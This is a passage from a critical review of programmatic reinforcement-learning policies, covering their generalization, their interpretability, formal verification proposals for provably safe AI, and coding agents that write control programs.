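In the original 2020 experiments, the machine chosen as the best of five never failed at this task. In the rerun, only one run in 15 produced a machine that always works. At that rate, five runs would include at least one such machine about 29% of the time. The 2020 result may therefore be partly due to luck, though the two studies may also differ in their details.

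On average, both kinds of policy did badly in tighter gaps. But the two state machines that solved every training case also solved every tighter case, and none of the six networks that solved every training case did. If the kind of policy made no difference, the two successes among these eight policies would both be state machines only one time in 28. This is some evidence that programs generalize better, although it rests on only two machines. Someone who can train many policies and test them in ordinary gaps would do better with state machines, but someone who has to use the first policy they get would do about equally badly with either.

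### What explains the difference?

Slower driving explains part of the racing results. On Aalborg, the NDPS programs and the cautious networks were both much slower than the original networks, and both transferred. But on CG-Speedway-1, the NDPS program's laps took only 13% longer than the original network's, and it still finished both new tracks. The cautious networks' laps took about 42% longer, and some of those networks still crashed. The program must have had some advantage there besides driving slowly, unless its three successes were luck.

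A related explanation is that program searches are worse at maximizing return on the training track. A network may learn exactly how fast it can take every bend of that track, and those speeds are dangerous on a track with sharper bends. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* conjectures that NDPS and PROPEL would stop generalizing if they optimized their policies better. The PROPEL results fit this conjecture because the trees were faster than the PID programs on every training track and finished half as many new pairs. But trees and PID programs also differ in form. A PID controller responds in proportion to the error, even when the error is larger than any in training, while a tree can output only the fixed values it has learned.

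The number of inputs clearly matters in Karel. In racing, the published acceleration programs read two of the 29 sensors, whereas a network can pick up accidental patterns in all of them. A direct test of whether this matters would be to train networks with the original reward but give them only the sensors that the programs read. The 2025 study didn't do this, so it can't separate the effect of fewer inputs from that of slower driving.

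The form of the program matters when a loop lets the policy continue for as long as a task requires. This is why LEAPS kept some skills on large grids and lost others. A neural network can sometimes keep going as long as needed too, because a policy that runs at every step already repeats its behavior.

In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the 2026 version of the study, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues argue that generalization depends on two conditions. The set of possible policies must contain one that generalizes, and the search must be able to find it. In their view, earlier programs and networks met the first condition about equally well, because the programming languages could express much the same policies as the networks. Changing the inputs and the reward helped the networks meet the second.

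The Karel results support this account. An LSTM can represent a rule for following walls, but training didn't find one that worked in large mazes. Trivedi and colleagues hand-wrote a Harvester program with nested loops, which shows that their language could express a solution that LEAPS failed to find. The account is less useful for predicting results, because it doesn't specify which policies a given search will find.

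Rajabpour and colleagues also conclude that networks can generalize at least as well as programs on all three benchmarks. The 2025 figures support this best for Karel. The racing results show that networks can transfer, but the samples are too small for a precise comparison. For parking, only the average success rate supports the conclusion.

### A maze that calls for memory

The 2025 study also proposes SparseMaze, a task on which programs should have a real advantage. It is a Karel maze with corridors two cells wide instead of one. The extra width breaks the simplest wall-following rule, "if the right is clear, turn right and move", because a robot that starts with an open cell to its right can circle the same four cells forever.

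The study had a language model, Qwen 2.5-Coder, write policies in Python. A system called FunSearch ran the programs, kept the good ones and asked the model for improvements. After 21 rounds, it had found breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for shortest paths:

```
put the start cell in a queue and mark it as visited
while the queue is not empty
    take the first cell out of the queue
    if it is the goal, return the path that led to it
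    for each open neighbor not yet visited
        mark it as visited and add it to the end of the queue
```

Cells leave the queue in order of their distance from the start, so the first path to reach the goal is a shortest one. The algorithm does not depend on the size of the maze. The program scored 1.00 on both the 20×20 mazes used in the search and 100×100 mazes. Networks with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a memory component similar to an LSTM, scored 0.09 and 0.11.

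This comparison has a serious flaw, because the two kinds of policy received different information. The program reads the complete map of walls and the positions of the robot and the goal. The network was supposed to work from the cells around the robot and its last action. The study criticizes earlier experiments for the same kind of mismatch, but this time it favors the program.

With a map, the program can plan the whole route before the robot moves. A robot without one couldn't use breadth-first search efficiently, because it would have to walk between consecutive cells in the queue, which may be far apart. The study acknowledges that the algorithm assumes the agent can "jump around".

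The networks did no worse on the large mazes than on the small ones, so their scores also show a failure to learn rather than a failure to generalize. The program's result comes from a single run, compared with 30 for the networks. Breadth-first search is standard in introductory algorithms textbooks, so the language model probably recalled it from its training data rather than discovering it.

SparseMaze may not require a queue. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal by any route, so a policy doesn't have to find the shortest path. A robot could walk straight to the nearest wall and then follow it, keeping the wall on its right. It would have to remember only whether it had reached the wall yet, and in a maze without closed loops it would eventually pass through every cell. A better test would give both policies the same map and reward only short paths.

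*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, 2026) offers a cleaner test of how neural networks handle shortest paths, because it measures language models' transfer to new maps separately from their transfer to longer paths. The models did well on new maps but consistently failed on longer paths. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't extend what the models could do. Extra computation at test time improved results but didn't fix the failures on longer paths. Breadth-first search avoids this problem because its loop applies the same steps to every cell, however long the path is.

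## How much of a programmatic policy can a person understand?

Measuring how well people understand a program requires human participants, while a simulator is enough to test whether it generalizes. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) notes that researchers commonly print a few programs and claim that they are interpretable. A reader can trace how a printed program chooses the next action, but it is harder to predict what the agent will do over a whole episode or to explain why the policy works.

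### Tracing, predicting and explaining

The 2026 CartPole program is about as readable as a policy can be, and tracing it takes only a little arithmetic.

To predict what the policy will do, a reader needs knowledge that isn't in the program. How much each weight matters depends on the range of its reading. The weight on the pole's angle, −6.6, is 21 times the weight on the cart's position, −0.31, but the angle can only reach about 0.21 radians before the episode ends, while the position can reach 2.4. At those limits, the angle changes the sum by about 1.4 and the position by 0.74. To predict a whole episode, the reader also has to know how each push changes the next four readings.

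Explaining the program is harder still, because one of its signs looks like a mistake. If the pole is upright and still, and the cart has stopped one unit to the right of the center, the sum is −0.47 and the program pushes the cart right, farther from the center. This works because moving the base to the right tips the pole to the left. The program then pushes left to catch the pole, which brings the cart back. A reader needs to know the physics of the cart to see why the sign is correct.

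Krishnan and colleagues use a definition of interpretability that ultimately aims to let people predict a model's behavior, but they leave measuring it to future work. Most papers on programmatic policies show only that a reader can trace an action.

### What a reader can learn from the Ant Cross Maze program

Qiu and Zhu offer a program found by π-PRL as an example of a highly interpretable policy. It guides a four-legged robot from the bottom of a maze to one of three goals. With the weights written into the conditions, it reads:

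```
if -0.202 - 2.052*x + 0.049*y + 0.440*goal_x + 0.181*goal_y
          + 0.241*angle + 1.443*distance > 0
then 95% UP + 5% LEFT
else if -0.416 + 1.333*x + 2.204*y - 2.217*goal_x + 2.132*goal_y
          + 1.878*angle + 0.331*distance > 0
then 95% LEFT + 5% RIGHT
else 13% DOWN + 87% RIGHT
```

The robot is at (x, y), and moving up the maze increases x. The angle is arctan(y/x), and the distance is how far the robot is from the point (0, 0).

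The three branches are easy to read, since the robot goes mainly up, mainly left or mainly right. The conditions are much harder because each one weighs six overlapping quantities. In the first condition, climbing lowers the sum through x, which has a weight of −2.052, but raises it through the distance, which has a weight of 1.443. On the center line, where y is 0, the net change is only −0.609 per unit. For the goal at (6, −6), up and to the right, the first sum on that line is 1.352 − 0.609x, which turns negative at about x = 2.2. The robot should therefore begin to favor the right-hand branch there. Away from the center line, the angle and distance no longer change in proportion to x and y, so the calculation is harder to do by hand.

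This version of π-PRL also uses sigmoids to blend the branches of each "if" statement instead of picking one. At (5, 0), with the same goal, the first branch has a weight of 0.16, the second almost 0 and the third 0.84. The resulting mixture is about 74% RIGHT, 15% UP and 11% DOWN.

To explain the program, Qiu and Zhu plot how active each branch is at every position in the maze. The plots show that the robot heads up and then curves right toward the goal at (6, −6), without using the second branch. For the goal at (12, 0), straight up the maze, they report that the first branch is almost fully active everywhere below the goal. In the printed program, however, the first sum at (10, 0) is about −1.0, so the branch's weight is only 0.27. The actual program may scale its inputs in a way the printed one omits. Even so, someone with only the printed program would wrongly predict that the robot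 turns right just before it reaches this goal.

UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT are neural networks, each trained beforehand by Qiu and Zhu to make the robot walk in one direction. Each takes the state of the robot's body as input and outputs commands for its joints. A reader of the program can tell roughly which route the robot takes, but not how it moves its legs or when it might fall. The percentages are also hard to interpret. "13% DOWN + 87% RIGHT" is a weighted average of two networks' joint commands, although it looks like a compass direction, and averaging the commands for two ways of walking might not make the robot walk.

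Programs that operate computers can have the same division. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's recorded actions into a script with loops, variables and two kinds of commands. Symbolic commands, such as keyboard shortcuts, run without a model. Neural commands, such as clicking on something described in words, use a model that looks at the screen. One script, written to turn every slide background in a presentation blue, succeeded in all three trials after an automatic repair. A person can check that the script's loop covers every slide, but not that the model will always click in the right place. The system therefore runs a separate check before each action that would change something.

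### Where the inputs come from

The racing programs are readable partly because the simulator supplies inputs with clear meanings, such as engine speed and track position. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) argues more generally that people can explain the parts of a decision tree only if its inputs are interpretable.

Many programs for Atari games also receive inputs prepared by other software. *GRAIL* (2026) uses OCAtari, which reads the game's internal memory and lists the objects on the screen with their properties. A set of logical rules takes these objects as input. But the rules don't fully determine what the agent does, because GRAIL mixes their output with that of a pixel-based neural policy, in proportions that change with the situation.

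A decision tree is hard to understand when its inputs have no names. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained networks to play Ms. Pac-Man from the screen, used a neural network to reduce each image to 16 numbers (features), and fitted decision trees to them. In one example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These steps are easy to follow, but nobody can say what the features measure. A language model asked to explain the decision only restated which features were above or below their thresholds.

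The same method gives a much clearer tree for LunarLander, whose inputs are physical quantities. If the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and isn't rotating faster than 0.02, the tree fires the main engine, which makes sense as a way to slow a descent. However, the printed trees stop after three tests to keep them legible, and the trees that earned the reported returns are larger.

A reader can spot some faults even when the inputs aren't named. One Ms. Pac-Man tree has only a single leaf, because the network it imitates chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded situations.

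The alternative is to train a network to find objects that people can name. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) measures how much this lowers game scores. Its detector learns from unlabeled game images. Ordinary code then calculates relations such as distance and speed, a neural policy learns to act on them, and a rule-extraction algorithm converts that policy into if-then rules. The paper compares this detector with exact object data from OCAtari, using two network sizes, each with a full and a reduced set of relations. The table gives the best average score among these four settings. The maximum is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

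| Policy | Source of the objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Game memory | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| If-then rules | Game memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Neural network | Learned detector | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| If-then rules | Learned detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Neural network | None (uses the image) | 16.4 | 90.3 |

With the learned detector, the rules scored 4% lower in Pong and 43% lower in Boxing. The Pong result depends heavily on the setting, because the rules with the learned detector scored below zero in the other three settings. Each score is an average over only five episodes. In a third game, Skiing, the detector often labeled trees as the player, and the researchers didn't train a policy.

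A detection error can make a readable rule misleading. For example, a rule might move the paddle up when the ball is above it. If the detector misses the ball, Grandien and colleagues' system fills in zeros, and the rule treats them as a real position. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) limits its symbolic policy to the coordinates of objects that are present. Otherwise, the policy could exploit the coordinates of missing objects, which would make it uninterpretable. But this system uses a neural network to act in the game, because coordinates alone can't express everything the agent needs.

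### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with people take time and money, so several researchers have tried to measure readability automatically. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distinguish between working out one action and reading the whole policy. A full decision tree seven levels deep contains 127 tests, but a reader needs only seven of them to find the next action. Kohler and colleagues therefore measure both the time a computer takes to choose an action and the size of the policy in bytes.

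One study distilled trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, weighted sums and small networks. To compare them fairly, it rewrote the policies as plain Python that carries out one operation at a time. Trees scored as more interpretable than networks by computing time, but by program size a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The number of inputs was the best predictor of both measures. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which had 20 inputs in the version tested, but none solved Seaquest, which had 180.

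These measures suit trees better than programs with loops. Kohler and colleagues' method writes out every operation, so the size of a program with a WHILE loop would depend on how often the loop runs, even though a person reads the loop only once. Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean, so renaming "vertical speed" to "feature 13" would hardly change the score. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves in a tree as its measure and acknowledges that only controlled studies with users can show whether smaller trees are easier to understand.

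Researchers also disagree about whether people can explain and edit trees whose tests are weighted sums, like those in the Ant program. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that they can. Bashir and colleagues think this is likely for small trees with few inputs but unlikely for deep trees with many inputs.

Their own measure, the LINT score, tests whether a program's behavior survives translation into ordinary language:

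1. One copy of a language model receives the program and a description of its programming language, and explains the program without jargon or line-by-line instructions.
2. A second copy checks the explanation for programming terms. If it finds any, the first copy writes a new explanation.
3. A third copy receives only the explanation and the description of the language, and tries to write the program again.
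4. Software compares the behavior of the new program with that of the original. The third copy gets five attempts, and the best one counts.

In a first test by Bashir and colleagues, GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary C programs for simple problems, such as sorting, but none of ten deliberately obscure programs for the same problems.

They then tested 20 MicroRTS strategies found by the Local Learner and 10 written by people. To make a strategy harder to read, they added code that doesn't change its behavior. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original, and how often the two programs had the same result against ten opponents. The last column compares each original with a random strategy from the same set, with no explanation involved.

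| Strategies and measure | Original | Some useless code | More useless code | Random strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized, same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Synthesized, same result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 | 0.615 |
| Human-written, same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 | Not tested |
| Human-written, same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 | Not tested |

The scores fall as the amount of useless code grows, as they should. The random column shows that strategies from the same search already score 0.73 for matching actions, so a score of 0.73 means very little. When the programs contained the most useless code, GPT-4's explanations of the synthesized strategies were therefore no more useful than picking a strategy at random from the set.

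The main objection is that the score measures a language model's understanding rather than a person's. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a model may know more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program, or less about an unusual programming language than its users do. They still regard user studies as the best standard. The score also changes with the model. A newer model might work out which code is useless, which would raise the score without making the program any easier for a person to understand.

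An explanation can also include the right details but give them the wrong meaning. In one printed example, the command *harvest(25)* assigns up to 25 workers to collect resources, but GPT-4's explanation seems to treat the 25 as an amount of resources. The rebuilt program still contained *harvest(25)* and behaved exactly like the original by all of the study's measures. Even a correct explanation of this kind covers only what the strategy does, and the score doesn't test whether anyone knows why it wins.

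### Studies with human readers

The few studies with people mostly test whether they can trace a policy to the action it outputs. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants did this for CartPole with a decision tree, a list of rules and a small network. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a similar task with a tree for Ms. Pac-Man. In the 2026 ReShap study, 50 participants answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The study charts the answers and ratings but doesn't state an overall accuracy.

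The 50 participants apparently used the Ms. Pac-Man tree from 2025, not the new tree from the 2026 paper. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, many of them in the thousands, which fits the 2025 tree. The example from the new tree uses features 13, 7 and 11 and much smaller numbers. In one question, feature 12 is about 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is about 6,188. All three are below their thresholds in the 2025 tree, which are about 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695, so the answer is action 7. A participant can get this right by comparing three pairs of numbers, without knowing what the features mean or how Ms. Pac-Man works.

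Editing a program is a more demanding test of understanding than tracing it, because an editor has to predict what a change will do. The people who improved LEAPS's Karel programs in 2021 therefore gave better evidence that they understood them than a correct trace would. But those programs were short, their conditions had descriptive names like *frontIsClear*, and at least one of the edits suited only one grid size.

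Trust ratings are even harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues' participants all rated the same tree, so a high rating could reflect either real understanding or misplaced trust. Hu and colleagues worry that readable code invites too much trust, and point out that a short program can still behave badly in unfamiliar situations. A study could test whether readers notice such problems by giving some of them a program with a planted fault and comparing their ratings with everyone else's.

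## Could program search keep up with the most capable agents?

Most of the programs described so far control a game character or a simulated robot. Some AI safety researchers want verified programs to replace powerful neural systems much more widely. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that neural networks should discover knowledge and algorithms, and that AI should then rewrite the results as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets stated requirements. Secure hardware would run the code only after checking the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

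Under this proposal, nobody has to trust the AI that writes the code. A proof can be checked quickly even if finding it took an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of only 300 lines for the mathematical proof language Metamath. They acknowledged in 2023 that AI could not yet verify code automatically at the scale they had in mind. By late 2026, AI systems were solving open research problems with computer-checked proofs, so this obstacle looks much smaller.

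*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a broader family of approaches. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* summarizes the method in three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system safe according to both.

The supporters also need their approach to be competitive, meaning that developers who adopt it lose little performance and spend little extra money. Otherwise, developers who skip it will have stronger systems, and few people will use the safer ones. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance. In their view, neural networks are powerful because gradient descent can train them, and this advantage ends with training. Once training has produced a good algorithm, ordinary software should be able to run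 it just as efficiently.

This argument leaves out the hard part, which is finding a program that performs as well as the network and is simple enough to check. Anyone can write out a network's additions and multiplications as a Python program that performs exactly as well, but that program is no easier to read or verify than the network. The results so far are mixed. NDPS programs took 13% to 45% longer per lap than networks, and PPO beat DiPRL on most simple control tasks, but synthesized programs won most of their matches against a neural champion in MicroRTS.

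### Proofs about the racing programs

Verma and colleagues proved that their 2018 racing programs keep the acceleration command between −54.53 and 53.03 and the steering command between −101.08 and 101.08, as long as the engine-speed reading is between 0 and 1 and the track position is between −1 and 1.

A reader can check the acceleration bound for the Aalborg program described earlier by hand. The program's largest term, 48.79 times the latest change in engine speed, stays between −48.79 and 48.79. The other terms add at most about 2.4 in either direction, so the command stays between about −51 and 51. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are not very useful in TORCS, because the simulator limits every command to a fixed range.

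They also proved a limit on how fast the acceleration command can change. If six successive changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The program multiplies a change in engine speed by 3.97 for the present error and by 48.79 for the latest change, or 52.76 in total, which gives at most 52.76 × 0.006, or about 0.317. If the car also enters or leaves the narrow central band, the program switches targets, which adds 0.161 and brings the total to about 0.478.

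Verma and colleagues also proved a similar property of an acceleration program found by PROPEL, which the solver Z3 took 0.49 seconds to verify. If the changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.003, the program's command changes by less than 0.63. In 2018, they knew of no tool that could verify their neural network in a reasonable time. The developers of Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, had tested it on networks up to 300 units wide, half the width of the racing network.

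These proofs cover only the commands a program issues in response to given sensor readings. They don't take the road into account, so a program could have every proven property and still drive into a wall. Some of PROPEL's programs did crash, even on the tracks where they were trained.

Proving that a car stays on the track requires a model of how it moves. In a very simple model, let p be the car's distance from the center line, with the edges of the track at −1 and 1. Suppose the program steers by −0.5p, a steering command u moves the car sideways by 0.4u, and bumps add a disturbance w of at most 0.1 in either direction. Then

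$$p_{\text{next}} = p + 0.4\,(-0.5p) + w = 0.8p + w$$

If p is between −0.5 and 0.5, its next value is at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 from the center. A car that starts within 0.5 of the center line therefore never leaves that range.

Even a correct proof guarantees safety only if the model's assumptions hold. If ice on the road allows a disturbance of 0.7, larger than the model assumes, a car at 0.5 can slide to 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, which is off the track.

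### Can anyone write the specification?

Andrew Dickson raises this problem in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, software could rarely get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a commenter who is evidently Omohundro argues at length that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience and that engineers already have formal models in each of their fields. The commenter adds that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones so that a proof is feasible. Another commenter answers that these models rest on approximations that vary by application, and often on measurements instead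 of derivations from basic physics.

Harm to other systems is even harder to specify. A programmer can state that a robot must never run two motors in opposite directions at once, but one commenter asks how to state that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests. A proof would have to cover all the software that the program might affect.

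Biology is harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Later in the discussion, Omohundro describes the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware against attacks by AI. This is more realistic because people design these systems and can state many of their requirements precisely. However, it restricts what an opaque agent can do instead of replacing the agent with a program.

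Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits of specification are fundamental and not just practical. The argument rests partly on a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This objection is weaker for programs built for verification, because their designers can try to avoid the hard cases, but avoiding them doesn't help the designers decide what the specification should say.

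### What coding agents change

Hill climbing in Karel could test up to a million programs because most random edits don't help. A coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, chooses its edits by looking at what went wrong. Two studies from September 2026 measure how well this works.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write Python programs for six Atari games. Each program plays one episode, and the model then revises it using the score and a record of the episode. After 20 episodes, the method keeps the highest-scoring program.

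In Pong, one program moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later:

```
target = ball height + 5 * change in ball height per step
```

If the ball is at 100 and moves down the screen by 3 pixels per step, the paddle now heads for 115. The revision also made the paddle follow its target more closely. In the next episode, the score rose from −8 to 18, out of a maximum of 21.

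Finding this program took 7 calls to the language model and 25,312 game steps. On Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, the programs scored higher than PPO networks trained for 20 million steps. They scored lower on the other three games, Pong, Breakout and Freeway. These are the best scores from single episodes, so typical scores may be lower. The step counts also don't account for any information about Atari games in the language model's training data.

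The programs were easy to adapt when only their constants were wrong. Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. In three of five cases where an existing program failed, refitting its constants let it survive the full 20,000 steps. Refitting didn't work when they reversed gravity, because that required a program with a different structure.

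For simulated robots, the larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes formulas for useful quantities, such as body posture or a regular rhythm, and a random search fits the weights that turn them into motor commands. The resulting HalfCheetah controller scored 3,959 and ran 213 meters in 1,000 steps, beating the planning methods in the study by a wide margin. The neural network in Qiu and Zhu's experiments scored more than three times as high, but its training setup was different. The Humanoid controller scored 473 even though it typically ended up 0.44 meters behind where it started, because the task rewards the robot for every step it stays up.

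In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 28 simulated environments. In most, a robot has to decide which objects to move and how to move them, for example when it packs parts onto a rack. Each run had a language model budget of $20. The finished program then had to solve 100 new versions of the task without help from the model. The table shows average success rates over five runs per environment. Only 16 environments have a hand-engineered planner to compare with.

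| Method | 16 environments with a planner | All 28 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered planner | 47% | Not available |
| Program by GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 51% |
| Program by Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 74% |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 86% |

The ability to run experiments mattered a lot. Opus 5 reached only 28% when it could see the simulator's source code but could not choose its own tests, and 7% with its first attempt. In one successful run, it moved a robot arm holding a cube and used the cube's positions to correct its model of the arm, which reduced the typical error from 38.9 millimeters to 1.8.

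The finished programs also ran quickly. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged about half a second of computation per task, compared with 29 seconds for the planners.

Some tasks remained almost unsolved. Astra's programs succeeded 14% of the time at moving many small objects in the three-dimensional version of a scooping task, and 3% of the time at a sweeping task. Results could also vary greatly between runs. On one task, putting cubes on a shelf, the success rate of Opus 5's programs ranged from 0% to 100%.

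In one sorting task, Astra had to guess the specification by inferring from rewards and images which bin each cube belonged in. Its programs assigned the cubes by their order in the data, a rule that worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty. When Astra could read the goal in the source code, its success rate rose from 43% to 95%. Proving that the original programs followed their rule would not have revealed that the rule was wrong.

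Merler and colleagues compare the programs with planners and other language-model methods, but not with neural policies trained on the same tasks. Their results show that program search has become efficient and effective, but leave open whether programs match the best networks.

### Perception and length

Both studies give their programs information that a robot with a camera would have to infer. Ahmed and colleagues' programs receive lists of objects with their positions and speeds, or a robot's joint angles and speeds. Merler and colleagues' programs receive the complete state of every object, and the agent can experiment in a simulator while it writes them.

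A neural network can supply such inputs from images, but a proof then needs a limit on the network's errors. In the driving example, suppose the measured position is off by at most 0.1. The program steers by −0.5 times the measured position, so the error adds at most 0.02 to the car's next distance from the center. A car that starts within 0.6 of the center stays there, since 0.48 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.6. It is hard to show that the network's error never exceeds 0.1, including in fog or on an unfamiliar road. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems.

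Programs can also become too long to read. Opus 5's programs often search through large sets of precomputed options and have rules for retrying after failures. None of Merler and colleagues' five research questions is about whether people can understand the programs.

A person doesn't need to read a program to confirm that it meets its specification if a machine has checked the proof. But they still have to understand the code to find a danger that the specification omits or to change the program safely.

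### Programs and general agents

The most capable agents of late 2026 do much more varied work than these programs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra about 21%. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

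Astra has a different role in each set of results. In Merler and colleagues' experiments, it writes a program that then does the work. This makes sense because the same kind of task recurs with different objects. In a freelance project, the agent has to interpret the client's instructions and judge whether the result is good. The next project may be completely different, so a program written for the last one may be of little use.

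A policy that replaced Astra here would have to do all of this without calling a neural model. The two September studies didn't attempt this, so their success rates are little evidence of whether it's possible. The scripts in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, which are closer to office work, still rely on a neural model to look at the screen.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a related objection. The speaker welcomes verified software wherever it works better, but doubts that it will beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. If the speaker is right, some tasks would still go to opaque systems, and the risks of those systems would remain.

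Coding agents also make neural policies easier to produce. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test for agents that control robots, lets each agent choose between writing control code, training a policy and using existing policies as tools. It cites one system in which coding agents wrote, without any demonstrations, a controller for pushing a T-shaped block into place, and another in which they trained policies that reached 99% success on delicate tasks, such as organizing a box of pins. Making programs easier to write therefore doesn't automatically make them more competitive.

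### Turning parts of a network into programs

Another option is to keep the network and convert the parts that have a simple description. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues did this for whole recurrent networks trained on small algorithmic tasks. According to *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026), their method turns such a network into a state machine and then into Python code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which a network learned to add numbers and software extracted its algorithm as Python code. The researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

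Hayes and colleagues applied program synthesis to language models. They converted attention heads, the components that determine how much each word (or piece of a word) draws on the others. A head's attention pattern is a table of weights, with one row for each word. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of these patterns and asked for Python programs that predict them from the text alone. They scored the match between the real weights A and the predicted weights Â by

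$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose one row of real weights is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the program predicts (1, 0, 0). The smaller values at each position add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match.

Writing 1,664 programs for four models cost about $150. The best program for a head was usually written for a different head. In GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, the best matches averaged between 0.6 and 0.8. Replacing a quarter of the heads' patterns with programs increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by as little as 16% on average. On multiple-choice tests, programs could replace the patterns of 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant drop in accuracy.

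Many of those heads may contribute little. Deleting them worked almost as well on the tests as replacing them with programs until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Programs had a clear advantage only beyond that point. Many of the best-fitting programs are also very simple, and some direct most of the attention to the first word of the text.

The converted models are still mostly neural. A program replaces only the table of weights, while the network still computes the information those weights combine and does all the later processing. So even a proof about every converted head would not establish what the model will write. The three models are also tiny compared with the agents that score well on freelance work.
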